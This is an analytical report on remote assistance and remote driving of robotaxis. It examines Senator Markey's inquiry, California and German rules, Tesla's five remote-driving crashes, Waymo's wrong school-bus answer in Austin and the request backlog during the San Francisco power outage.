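May Mobility has a point that companies' figures are hard to compare, since one company may count every cleanliness check while another counts only the answers that changed a car's path. Markey's letters include an example. In 2021 a former Waymo operator told Reuters that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day, yet for 2020 Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles. The two figures may well count different things. A common definition would solve this problem,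 and the lack of one is a poor reason for companies to withhold their figures.

Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. The mix of requests has therefore changed, but the total number may not have fallen, because the share would also drop if other kinds of request became more common.

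The second complaint was about standards. Markey's office said that each company has in effect set its own latency limit because there is no federal one. Companies also set their own working conditions. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's assistants work just under seven hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Markey added in his February letters that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober. The companies have their own rules on sobriety. Waymo, for example, randomly tests 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months.

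A federal rule on shifts and training for remote assistants would probably do more good than a limit on latency. A tired assistant is more likely to misread a line of cones, and the experiments on delay tested people who were driving, so their results may not apply to assistants who only give advice.

Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines drew the most heated criticism. It is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, and it accepts their Philippine driving licences. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few staff whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because road rules differ from place to place.

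McNamara replies that the Philippine staff must have clean driving records and good English, are trained by Waymo on local US road rules, and do not handle the most complex emergencies. He also disputes that distance causes much delay. Waymo's two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency, and he compares the delays to the blink of an eye, which takes 100 to 400 ms. Markey's office answers that the latency from abroad is still two-thirds higher. That difference is a tenth of a second each way, which is very little for a person answering a question.

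Licensing is a better argument than latency, because an assistant who has never driven in the United States may not know a local convention that a Texan would recognise at once. Waymo certifies its assistants by testing them on the tasks they perform, which is more relevant than an ordinary driving test. But Waymo sets and marks the tests itself, while a state issues licences independently. Markey's office asks whether the assistant who gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus held a US licence, but does not show that a licence would have prevented the mistake.

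### Whether advising is a kind of driving

Licences matter more if the assistants are in some sense drivers, and Koopman believes they are. His example is a car whose ADS cannot recognise the colour of a traffic light and sends the question to an assistant. An assistant who answers has completed part of the dynamic driving task, even without touching a pedal. Koopman says a reported Waymo mishap involved this kind of question.

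Koopman then examines Waymo's testimony to the Senate, which said that the car is always "in charge of" the driving task. He argues that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. Waymo also described the remote assistant's answer as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that the same is true of an accelerator pedal, which car computers have for decades treated as one input among many when deciding how much power to send to the wheels. He suggests that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, and then return to Level 4.

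Waymo defends this arrangement on the grounds that the ADS always makes the decision. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, makes a similar argument in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026). He likens remote assistance to phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant hears the friend's view but remains responsible for the final answer. He also compares assistants to air traffic controllers, and points out that nobody concludes that a taxi driver who radios a dispatcher cannot drive. A car that never asked for help would either freeze or guess, and he considers both worse than asking.

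Miller is right that asking for help can be good design, but his comparisons do less to settle whether the helper needs regulation. Air traffic controllers do not fly the aircraft, but they need qualifications and are accountable for their instructions because pilots act on them. The quiz contestant may have some idea of the answer, while an ADS that cannot tell whether a light is red has little to check the assistant's answer against. Miller also thinks that employing assistants abroad makes accountability and oversight harder, and that the industry has been too reluctant to talk about them.

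Koopman's account of the traffic light is convincing, but his Level 2 suggestion goes too far. At Level 2, a human driver must supervise the car continuously and be ready to brake or steer. A Waymo assistant does not supervise the car this way and has no brake to press. She is better described as performing one part of the driving task, recognition, while the ADS performs the rest. Because she performs that part, her answer matters for safety, and a company cannot dismiss the question by saying that she does not drive.

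Legal responsibility remains unsettled. Waymo says that the car is responsible for its own driving. Koopman objects that a car cannot be legally responsible because it is not a legal person. If an assistant counts as a driver, this raises questions about her licence, which country's courts have authority over her, and who pays after a crash. A company therefore has a legal interest in limiting its staff to advising, whatever its engineers think about latency, although no company gave Markey this as a reason.

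### How California draws the line

California's rules distinguish between advising a robotaxi remotely and driving it remotely. The definitions are in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. The DMV announced the rules' approval on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

These rules define a remote assistant as a person outside the driver's seat who can give a car information or advice so that it can continue its trip when it cannot manage a situation. The assistant can also give the car revised goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. The definition expressly excludes remote driving. A remote driver is a person outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task", or its fallback, in real time. The rules give braking, steering, accelerating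 and changing gear as examples.

Most cases are clearly either remote assistance or remote driving, but Koopman's traffic light example is not. The same rules include recognising and classifying objects and events in the dynamic driving task. Someone who identifies a red light for a waiting car is giving it information, which makes her a remote assistant. But she is arguably also performing part of the driving task in real time, which would make her a remote driver. The examples of braking and steering suggest that the department had physical control in mind, which would make her an assistant, though the wording does not quite exclude the other reading.

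Remote assistants in California must hold a valid driving licence and have training and certification for each type of request they answer. The list of qualifications does not specify a US licence. The state also requires a record of which jurisdiction issued each licence, which would make little sense if only US licences counted.

The rules also require some of the information Markey could not obtain. A company that wants to test or deploy driverless cars must state the average and maximum latency between the car and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested that its operations can handle those delays. This requirement sets no upper limit on latency.

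Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a California driverless testing permit for lighter vehicles have also had to certify that remote staff can help when an emergency worker needs a car out of the way. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the emergency worker move it, or make it move as that worker directs. Any one of these is enough, so a company can comply without remote driving. When a car becomes immobilised, the company must report how it was moved, and the form lists a car "driven by the remote driver" separately from one moved by a remote assistant's command. A remote worker can therefore order a stopped car to move and still count as an assistant, provided the ADS does the driving.

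## Tesla, Apollo Go and German law, where remote driving is allowed

Tesla lets its remote staff do more than the other six companies in Markey's inquiry. As a last resort, an employee in an office can steer and accelerate a stuck robotaxi. Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, has also developed remote driving. Germany has separate rules for people who supervise a driverless car and people who drive a car remotely.

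### When Tesla's staff may take over

Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy and business development, explained the company's rules in a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026. Most of the work she describes is remote assistance. Staff in Austin and Palo Alto watch a queue of requests from the ADS or passengers, and they connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns it to them. They can talk to the passenger, advise the ADS, change the car's path or destination, restart its systems and unlock its doors. They can also move the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed.

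Remote driving, which Steakley calls "the final escalation maneuver", is for cases in which all of this has failed. An employee can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, she writes that direct input must begin from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. The car also limits acceleration and checks the connection and its own condition before it accepts a command.

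Steakley says the purpose of remote driving is to move a car out of "a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A robotaxi stopped halfway across a junction is one example.

The 10 mph limit reduces the harm a mistake can do, because a car at 10 mph has about one-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Latency still matters, since the car covers more than two metres in half a second. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst-case figure for latency. Aurora gave none either, but the omission is more serious for Tesla because Aurora's staff cannot drive its lorries remotely.

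### Tesla's testimony to the Senate

In February 2026, Tesla testified to the Senate that nobody can access a car's driving controls from outside the car. In the March letter, Steakley wrote that staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control", which contradicts the testimony if both statements are taken at face value.

The statements can be reconciled if the testimony was about computer security. Steakley writes that the ADS has to grant access and that the car enforces the limits on speed and acceleration. Tesla may therefore mean that no outside command goes straight to the steering or brakes, because it must first pass through onboard software that can block it. An intruder who got into the channel would then face the same 10 mph limit as an employee, unless the intruder could alter the software that enforces it.

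This reading makes the testimony accurate only in a narrow sense. A senator who heard that the controls were out of reach would reasonably have concluded that nobody outside the car could drive it, but Tesla's staff could. They had already crashed two cars while driving them remotely, in July 2025 and January 2026.

The public did not know about those crashes at the time. Companies must report crashes involving an automated driving system to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla was the only company to withhold the written account in every report as confidential business information. It released the accounts in May 2026, three months after the testimony.

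### Five crashes under remote driving

By October 2026 Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote driver was at the controls. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two most recent, and an earlier Electrek article covers the other three.

| When and where | What the remote driver was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
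| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting a car out of a dead-end street | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Moving a car out from between a concrete mixer lorry and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
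| August 2026, Austin | Driving along an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

In the first two crashes, a safety monitor, a Tesla employee riding in the car, had asked for help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car was carrying passengers. The monitor in the July crash had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. The January crash scraped a wing and a tyre. Tesla reported only property damage in the other three.

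The remote drivers were within the 10 mph limit in all five crashes, so the limit probably kept the damage small. The crashes do not all point to the same weakness.

At 9 mph a car travels two metres in half a second, so late images could have contributed to the collision with the barricade, though Tesla's account does not establish that they did. Delay is a poor explanation for the Dallas crash, because at 0.4 mph the car would have moved only about nine centimetres in half a second. The operator more likely had trouble judging a very small gap from camera images, without being able to lean out of a window or feel the first contact. In Houston the stump was hidden, and a driver in the car might have hit it too.

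Tesla's description of the Houston crash also leaves some doubt about who was driving when. The company wrote that the car entered the slope "while the ADS was being supported remotely", which could mean that the ADS was acting on advice. It wrote that the operator then hit the stump while continuing to recover the car, so a person was driving at that point. Tesla calls the operator a "remote assistance operator" even though she was doing the work of a remote driver.

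The official data has the same problem. NHTSA's form has a field for the type of driver or operator, and Tesla entered a remote one in only three of the five reports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, found that Tesla had also marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Anyone who counted remote-driving crashes from the operator field alone would miss two of them and could blame the automated system for both.

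### What the crash reports can tell

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after crashes, so a takeover that freed a car without hitting anything would not appear in them. Tesla has not told Markey or the public even roughly how many takeovers succeeded.

Motorhead counts 24 reported crashes of Tesla robotaxis without a safety monitor up to September 2026, and a remote operator was driving in three of them, or one in eight. If Tesla's staff really drive only as a last resort, and at no more than 10 mph, they must cover far less than an eighth of the distance. Remote driving therefore probably leads to many more reported crashes per mile than the ADS does.

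That does not mean the remote drivers are worse than the software, because they take over where the ADS cannot continue, and squeezing past a concrete mixer is harder than driving an ordinary mile of road. The fair comparison would be with an employee who got behind the wheel and drove the same stuck cars out, but nobody has published one.

Motorhead also notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote person driving. This is expected, since neither company lets its staff drive remotely. It does not show how often bad advice contributed to a crash, because the ADS would still have been driving then.

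Tesla's own safety report covers its driverless service from 22 January to 18 October 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla claims 3.1 million miles without a robotaxi injuring anyone, and that it includes collisions in which a remote operator was assisting or had taken control. Tesla is right to include them, since a passenger wants to avoid a crash whoever is driving. But the period begins after the July 2025 crash that injured the safety monitor, and the injury count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact.

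### Baidu's Apollo Go

Baidu presented a remote driving service over 5G in September 2020. It said the service let a person elsewhere take control of a car in exceptional emergencies, when the ADS could not manage alone. Baidu's description does not establish how often remote drivers take control or how well they drive.

A remote driver can move only one car at a time, which matters most when many cars stop together. Suppose a service has one remote driver for every three cars. That may be plenty when one car in a hundred is stuck, but if a fault stops every car at once, two-thirds of them will have to wait.

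A failure of the mobile network or the company's own servers could also cut remote drivers off from the images and controls just when the cars need help. Remote driving is therefore a better remedy for one stuck car than for a failure across a fleet. In a fleet-wide failure, a company still needs cars that can get out of traffic by themselves, and people who can travel to those that cannot.

### Two sets of rules in Germany

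Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. The Act requires a technical supervisor, defined as a person who can approve a manoeuvre for the car to carry out and can deactivate the automated driving system while the car is operating.

The first power is remote assistance, such as letting a car cross a solid line to pass a double-parked lorry. The Act requires the car to propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. The supervisor should approve one only if the data allows a proper assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

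When the supervisor uses the second power and switches the system off, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. In practice this is a stop command, which passengers must also have, and it does not let the supervisor drive the car.

The supervisor must also act on the car's warnings. Once the car has reached a minimal risk condition, she must contact the passengers without delay and arrange whatever safety requires. If the radio link fails, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Although the supervisor cannot drive the car, its owner must carry liability insurance that covers her, so the law treats her mistakes as a possible cause of damage.

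A separate ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, has allowed remote driving on German public roads since 1 December 2025. It is a five-year trial, and companies need official approval for the vehicle's remote-driving equipment and for the area where they use it. The person at the control station counts as the driver and has a driver's duties. The car does not need an ADS, so a company could have a remote driver deliver a hire car to a customer, who would then drive it away.

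| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | Remote-driving ordinance, in force since December 2025 |
| Who performs the dynamic driving task | The ADS | The person at the control station |
| What the person can do | Release a manoeuvre or deactivate the system | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| If the person's decision is dangerous | The car must refuse the manoeuvre | The person is responsible as the driver |

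A takeover like the one Steakley describes would go beyond the technical supervisor's powers. A company that wanted the same employee to approve manoeuvres and drive stuck cars would presumably have to satisfy both sets of rules. That is more demanding than a single permission for "remote operation", but it makes clear who is driving at any given moment, which is unclear from Tesla's report from Houston.

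### Whether direct control would be safer

People who favour direct control usually have a stopped car in mind, and their argument is good in that case. If the ADS rejects every suggested route, the car stays where it is, and each minute in a live lane exposes its passengers to a collision from behind and delays other traffic. Better advice does not help if the ADS keeps rejecting it, but a remote driver can override the ADS and move the car.

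Supporters of remote driving could point to the Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin. The car was already stationary, so rules like Tesla's would have allowed a takeover, and 10 mph would have been more than enough to finish the U-turn. A remote driver who was already connected might well have cleared the street before the police officer worked out how to disengage the system. Moving the car slowly would probably have been worth trying, even though the driver would have been manoeuvring among frightened people at night, with a camera view and no feel for the car.

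Remote driving is almost useless against a hazard a few seconds away, because latency and the remote driver's reaction time would use up most of those seconds. Tesla's rules also forbid remote operators from taking over a car that is moving faster than 2 mph.

Direct control also does not help when the ADS misreads a scene and sends no request for help. A passenger in a Tesla can ask for it, but the passenger may be asleep, and many cars are empty.

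Remote driving also weakens the main protection against bad advice, which is the ADS's ability to refuse it. Tesla's remote drivers hit a fence, a barricade, an SUV and a dumpster, all stationary and above ground. Steakley's list of safeguards covers speed, acceleration, the connection and the car's condition, but does not mention a check for obstacles. If the cars had one, it did not prevent these collisions.

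Adding such a check would bring back part of the original problem. A car wedged beside a concrete mixer may be stuck because its software classifies the gap as too narrow. The remote driver can free the car only if she can override the software, which means she can also override it when it is right. One compromise would be to keep automatic braking on during a takeover and make the remote driver override it deliberately, at walking pace, for each obstacle. That might have stopped the cars that hit the fence and the barricade at 8 and 9 mph. It would have helped less in Dallas, where the driver was trying to pass within centimetres of the SUV.

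The decision should also depend on how dangerous it would be to leave the car where it is. Steakley justifies remote driving by the need to move a car promptly out of a bad position. Yet of the five crashes, one happened in a dead-end street, one on a residential street and one in an alley, and a fourth began with a car stopped at the side of the road. Some of those cars may have been in somebody's way, but no published account describes an urgent danger. An employee could have travelled to most of them, though moving the car would have taken longer.

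A car stopped in a fast lane is different because another vehicle could hit it before anyone arrives. In that case, a slow and imperfect remote driver is probably safer than no driver. The case for direct control is strongest when it is limited to those few situations, with a low speed limit, trained staff and a public count of every takeover, including those that cause no harm.

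## A wrong answer about a school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question about it to a remote assistant. The assistant gave a wrong answer, and the car drove past while the bus was still picking up children. The car did not hit anyone.

The fullest account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

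The Waymo car was travelling east with nobody on board and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. Once the Waymo car had stopped, the ADS sent a request that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo car's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

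Much of the procedure worked. The ADS stopped, detected its own uncertainty and requested help, and a person was free to answer. Koopman's worry about a car that fails to detect its own uncertainty does not apply here. But the person gave a wrong answer, and the ADS acted on it.

### Why the ADS did not reject the answer

Waymo says the ADS can refuse an assistant's advice, but this check is better at catching advice that would cause a collision than advice that misreads a signal. The NTSB has not explained why the ADS accepted this answer, so the explanation that follows is an inference from how such a check could work.

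On East Oltorf Street, the ADS probably found nothing in the car's path, because a turning lane and a westbound lane lay between the car and the bus. But drivers have to stop for a school bus even when the road ahead is empty, because a child may step out from in front of the bus. A collision check cannot account for a child the sensors have not yet detected.

Waymo pointed out in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed a month earlier over similar violations, that the sensors that detect pedestrians keep working while a car passes a bus. That lowers the risk but does not remove it. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that in the Santa Monica collision, eleven days after the Austin event, the car braked hard but still hit the girl, at under 6 mph by Waymo's estimate.

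The ADS could also check the assistant's "No" against its own reading of the lights and stop arms, but an uncertain reading is a weak reason to overrule a person who is usually right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ADS puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 scenes like this, 700 buses have active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 7 of them. They correctly answer "No" for 297 of the other 300. So after a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls from 70% to 7 in 304, or about 2%. For a "No" to be as likely wrong as right, the ADS would have to be 99% sure beforehand that the signals were active, and it would then have little reason to ask.

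A 2% chance may still be too high for the car to pass the bus. Waiting for a bus whose signals are off would delay the car a little, but passing one that is loading could kill a child. Waymo could therefore program the ADS to accept a "Yes" immediately but to act on a "No" only when a second assistant agrees. The second assistant would add less protection if both saw the same unclear image.

Evidence from a source other than the cameras would be better. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggested that Waymo could use online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. The ADS could have used the same data to infer that a school bus was running its route and probably picking up children, regardless of what the assistant thought about the lights.

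NHTSA had asked about this possibility before the event. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, the agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the ADS or an assistant could decide that a car may pass one.

Before this, a Waymo car had acted on another wrong answer about what a signal was showing. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a January 2024 case in which a car went through a red light because of an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car.

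### What may have misled the assistant

The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the answer. Latency is an unlikely cause because the car was standing still. Unfamiliarity with Texas road rules was probably not the cause either, since the question was about what the images showed.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "No" could mean that the assistant took it for some other kind of bus, or that she recognised a school bus but thought its lights were off. The ADS could not determine which she meant from the answer alone. The question also left out what the car would do next. An assistant who read "May the car pass this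 school bus?" might have looked longer.

Her view may have been poor, although the weather was clear. The three westbound cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are off for part of each cycle, so she could have missed them in a quick glance. The car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so glare may also have affected its forward cameras. The NTSB mentions none of these as a cause. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video, but the NTSB does not say whether she did or how long she took to answer.

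Passing traffic may also have misled her. Drivers usually stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, so she might have concluded that the lights were off when several drove past. One went by just before she replied.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask its question, though the NTSB does not make that connection. If Shepardson is right, the same traffic may have misled both the ADS and the person who was supposed to correct it, which would make her answer a less independent check than it appears.

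Other details would help settle the matter, such as what the ADS had already detected, what its graphic showed the assistant, and whether she could answer that she was unsure. In its separate investigation of the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA also asked where the remote staff were and how much latency there was. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank.

The NTSB has not published a probable cause or safety recommendations for the Austin event. When the investigation began in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, so it could end in early 2027.

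### The recall and the other violations

The Austin school district had been recording Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, but the federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car there stopped for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October.

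Waymo traced the problem to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the defect. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a loading school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way.

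In the January event on East Oltorf Street, the ADS stayed where it was until the assistant replied, whereas in the cases behind the recall it decided by itself to drive on. The fix may have worked as intended that morning, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. The recall report does not mention remote assistance. NHTSA had asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident, which should show whether other wrong answers contributed.

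| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November 2025 | The Austin district demands that Waymo stop running at school-bus hours |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | The assistant in Novi answers "No" |
| 14 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus on a special-needs route |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens its investigation |
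| 25 March 2026 | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a review of the recall |

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district, in its demand of 20 November, counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it for most of that time. Violations in December and January are better evidence. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all. The violation on 25 March is now part of the NTSB's investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

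NHTSA's review, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, since most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This is surprising because 19 of the 24 violations in the district's figures date from before the end of November. NHTSA must be counting later incidents or other cities, or leaving out some early incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says the agency keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which.

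Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without being cited. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect did not lead to a citation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

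### Whether Waymo should have stopped running at school hours

The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo by email whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. If it had agreed, the empty car would not have been on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 a.m.

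Koopman thinks Waymo should have had to justify that refusal. Before the NTSB released its preliminary report, he wrote that the company appeared to have tried two fixes that failed, and asked why anyone should believe the next one would work. He argued that a person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, so states should consider a points system that could force a company to stop operating. He also suggested putting safety drivers back in the cars.

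Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered the criticism in January. He said the cars pass safely through thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that Waymo's performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". Koopman roughly estimated that it is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

Peña's statement helps test both claims, because he credited the district with reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. At that rate, human drivers would commit about 5,000 in half a school year. The district counted 24 by Waymo cars in that time, or about one for every 200 human violations. Waymo's cars would therefore match human drivers only if they made up about one in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus in Austin, or a larger share if human violations have since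 fallen. If the true share were one in 2,000, Koopman's estimate would be about right. Peña did not give the share, and without it his claim is hard to accept.

The lack of collisions only weakly supports Waymo, because most violations by human drivers do not end in a collision either. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street without hitting anyone.

In a 2026 talk, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman proposed that remote assistants and their employers should be accountable for an error if a human driver would be, but only as far as they could have avoided contributing to the harm. That would be fair to the assistant in Novi. She would share the blame if she had a clear view and was careless, but if the image was unclear and the question combined two things, most of the blame would fall on Waymo, which designed the request and chose to let the car act on a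 single "No".

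## Too many requests at once in the San Francisco power failure

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars drove past more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At others they stopped and asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. By early evening, requests were arriving faster than the assistants could answer them, and waiting cars blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

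### How the day went

Power failures began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In its January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble at junctions with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote assistants rose well above normal, and the assistants began to take longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

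Nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article, describes five such texts in three hours. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that all the reported locations were clear.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, which is the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event". After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 such retrievals. Some cars stopped more than once, so the authority was mistaken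 when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which was the number of stops.

Waymo points out that some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every one had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made only one long stop for every four or five signals they crossed. They got through most junctions, but got stuck at enough of them to block streets.

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble started. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo says they began in the evening. An hourly count of stops would settle this, but Waymo has published only the total, which it at first withheld. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026),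 a judge asks Waymo's lawyer how the number of stopped cars could be confidential. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later.

### What part the mobile network played

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the power failure also knocked out mobile networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this in an email, blaming the delays on the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity". The email was quoted in an article that LightSource reposted.

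A day later Waymo published *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which attributes the problem to a spike in requests and does not mention connectivity. Waymo's filing to the CPUC gives the same explanation.

The network probably slowed some answers, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Nearly all the cars eventually drove on, whereas many would have had to wait for somebody to move them if they had lost their connection completely. Cars without a connection also could not have added to a backlog of requests.

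The timing fits either explanation. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and an unlit signal is harder to recognise at night, so the ADS may have asked for help more often. But backup batteries at mobile phone masts often last only a few hours, so some masts may have failed at about that time. Waymo could resolve the question by publishing how long the data took to travel and how long each request waited for an assistant.

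In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for Stanford's cyberlaw site, Smith raised the further possibility that the assistants did answer but the cars rejected all their suggestions. Waymo's filing describes late answers, not rejected ones, but rejection might still explain why people had to retrieve some of the cars.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

If a company has 35 assistants on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 70 requests a minute. These numbers are invented. Waymo has not published how many requests arrived that evening.

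On an ordinary day, the office receives an average of 40 requests a minute. These requests are independent, since one car meeting a double-parked lorry doesn't make another car more likely to meet a line of cones. Their number therefore varies little from minute to minute, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the average, or about 6. A minute with more than 70 requests would be almost five standard deviations above the average, so the office would hardly ever have a long queue and might look overstaffed.

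A power failure makes many cars send requests for help at the same time and for the same reason. If 100 requests arrive each minute and operators can handle only 70, the queue grows by 30 every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 150 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 | 300 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |
| 20 | 600 | 8 minutes 34 seconds |

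From about the fifth minute, every car that sent a new request would stand still long enough to count as a stoppage event. If demand fell back after ten minutes to 40 requests a minute, the assistants would need another ten minutes to clear the queue.

In this example, 15 more assistants would have prevented the queue, but only if they had been at their desks when the surge began. Cutting requests by 30% would also have prevented it. A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car can't reach another dark signal and send another request, but by then much of the fleet would be standing still.

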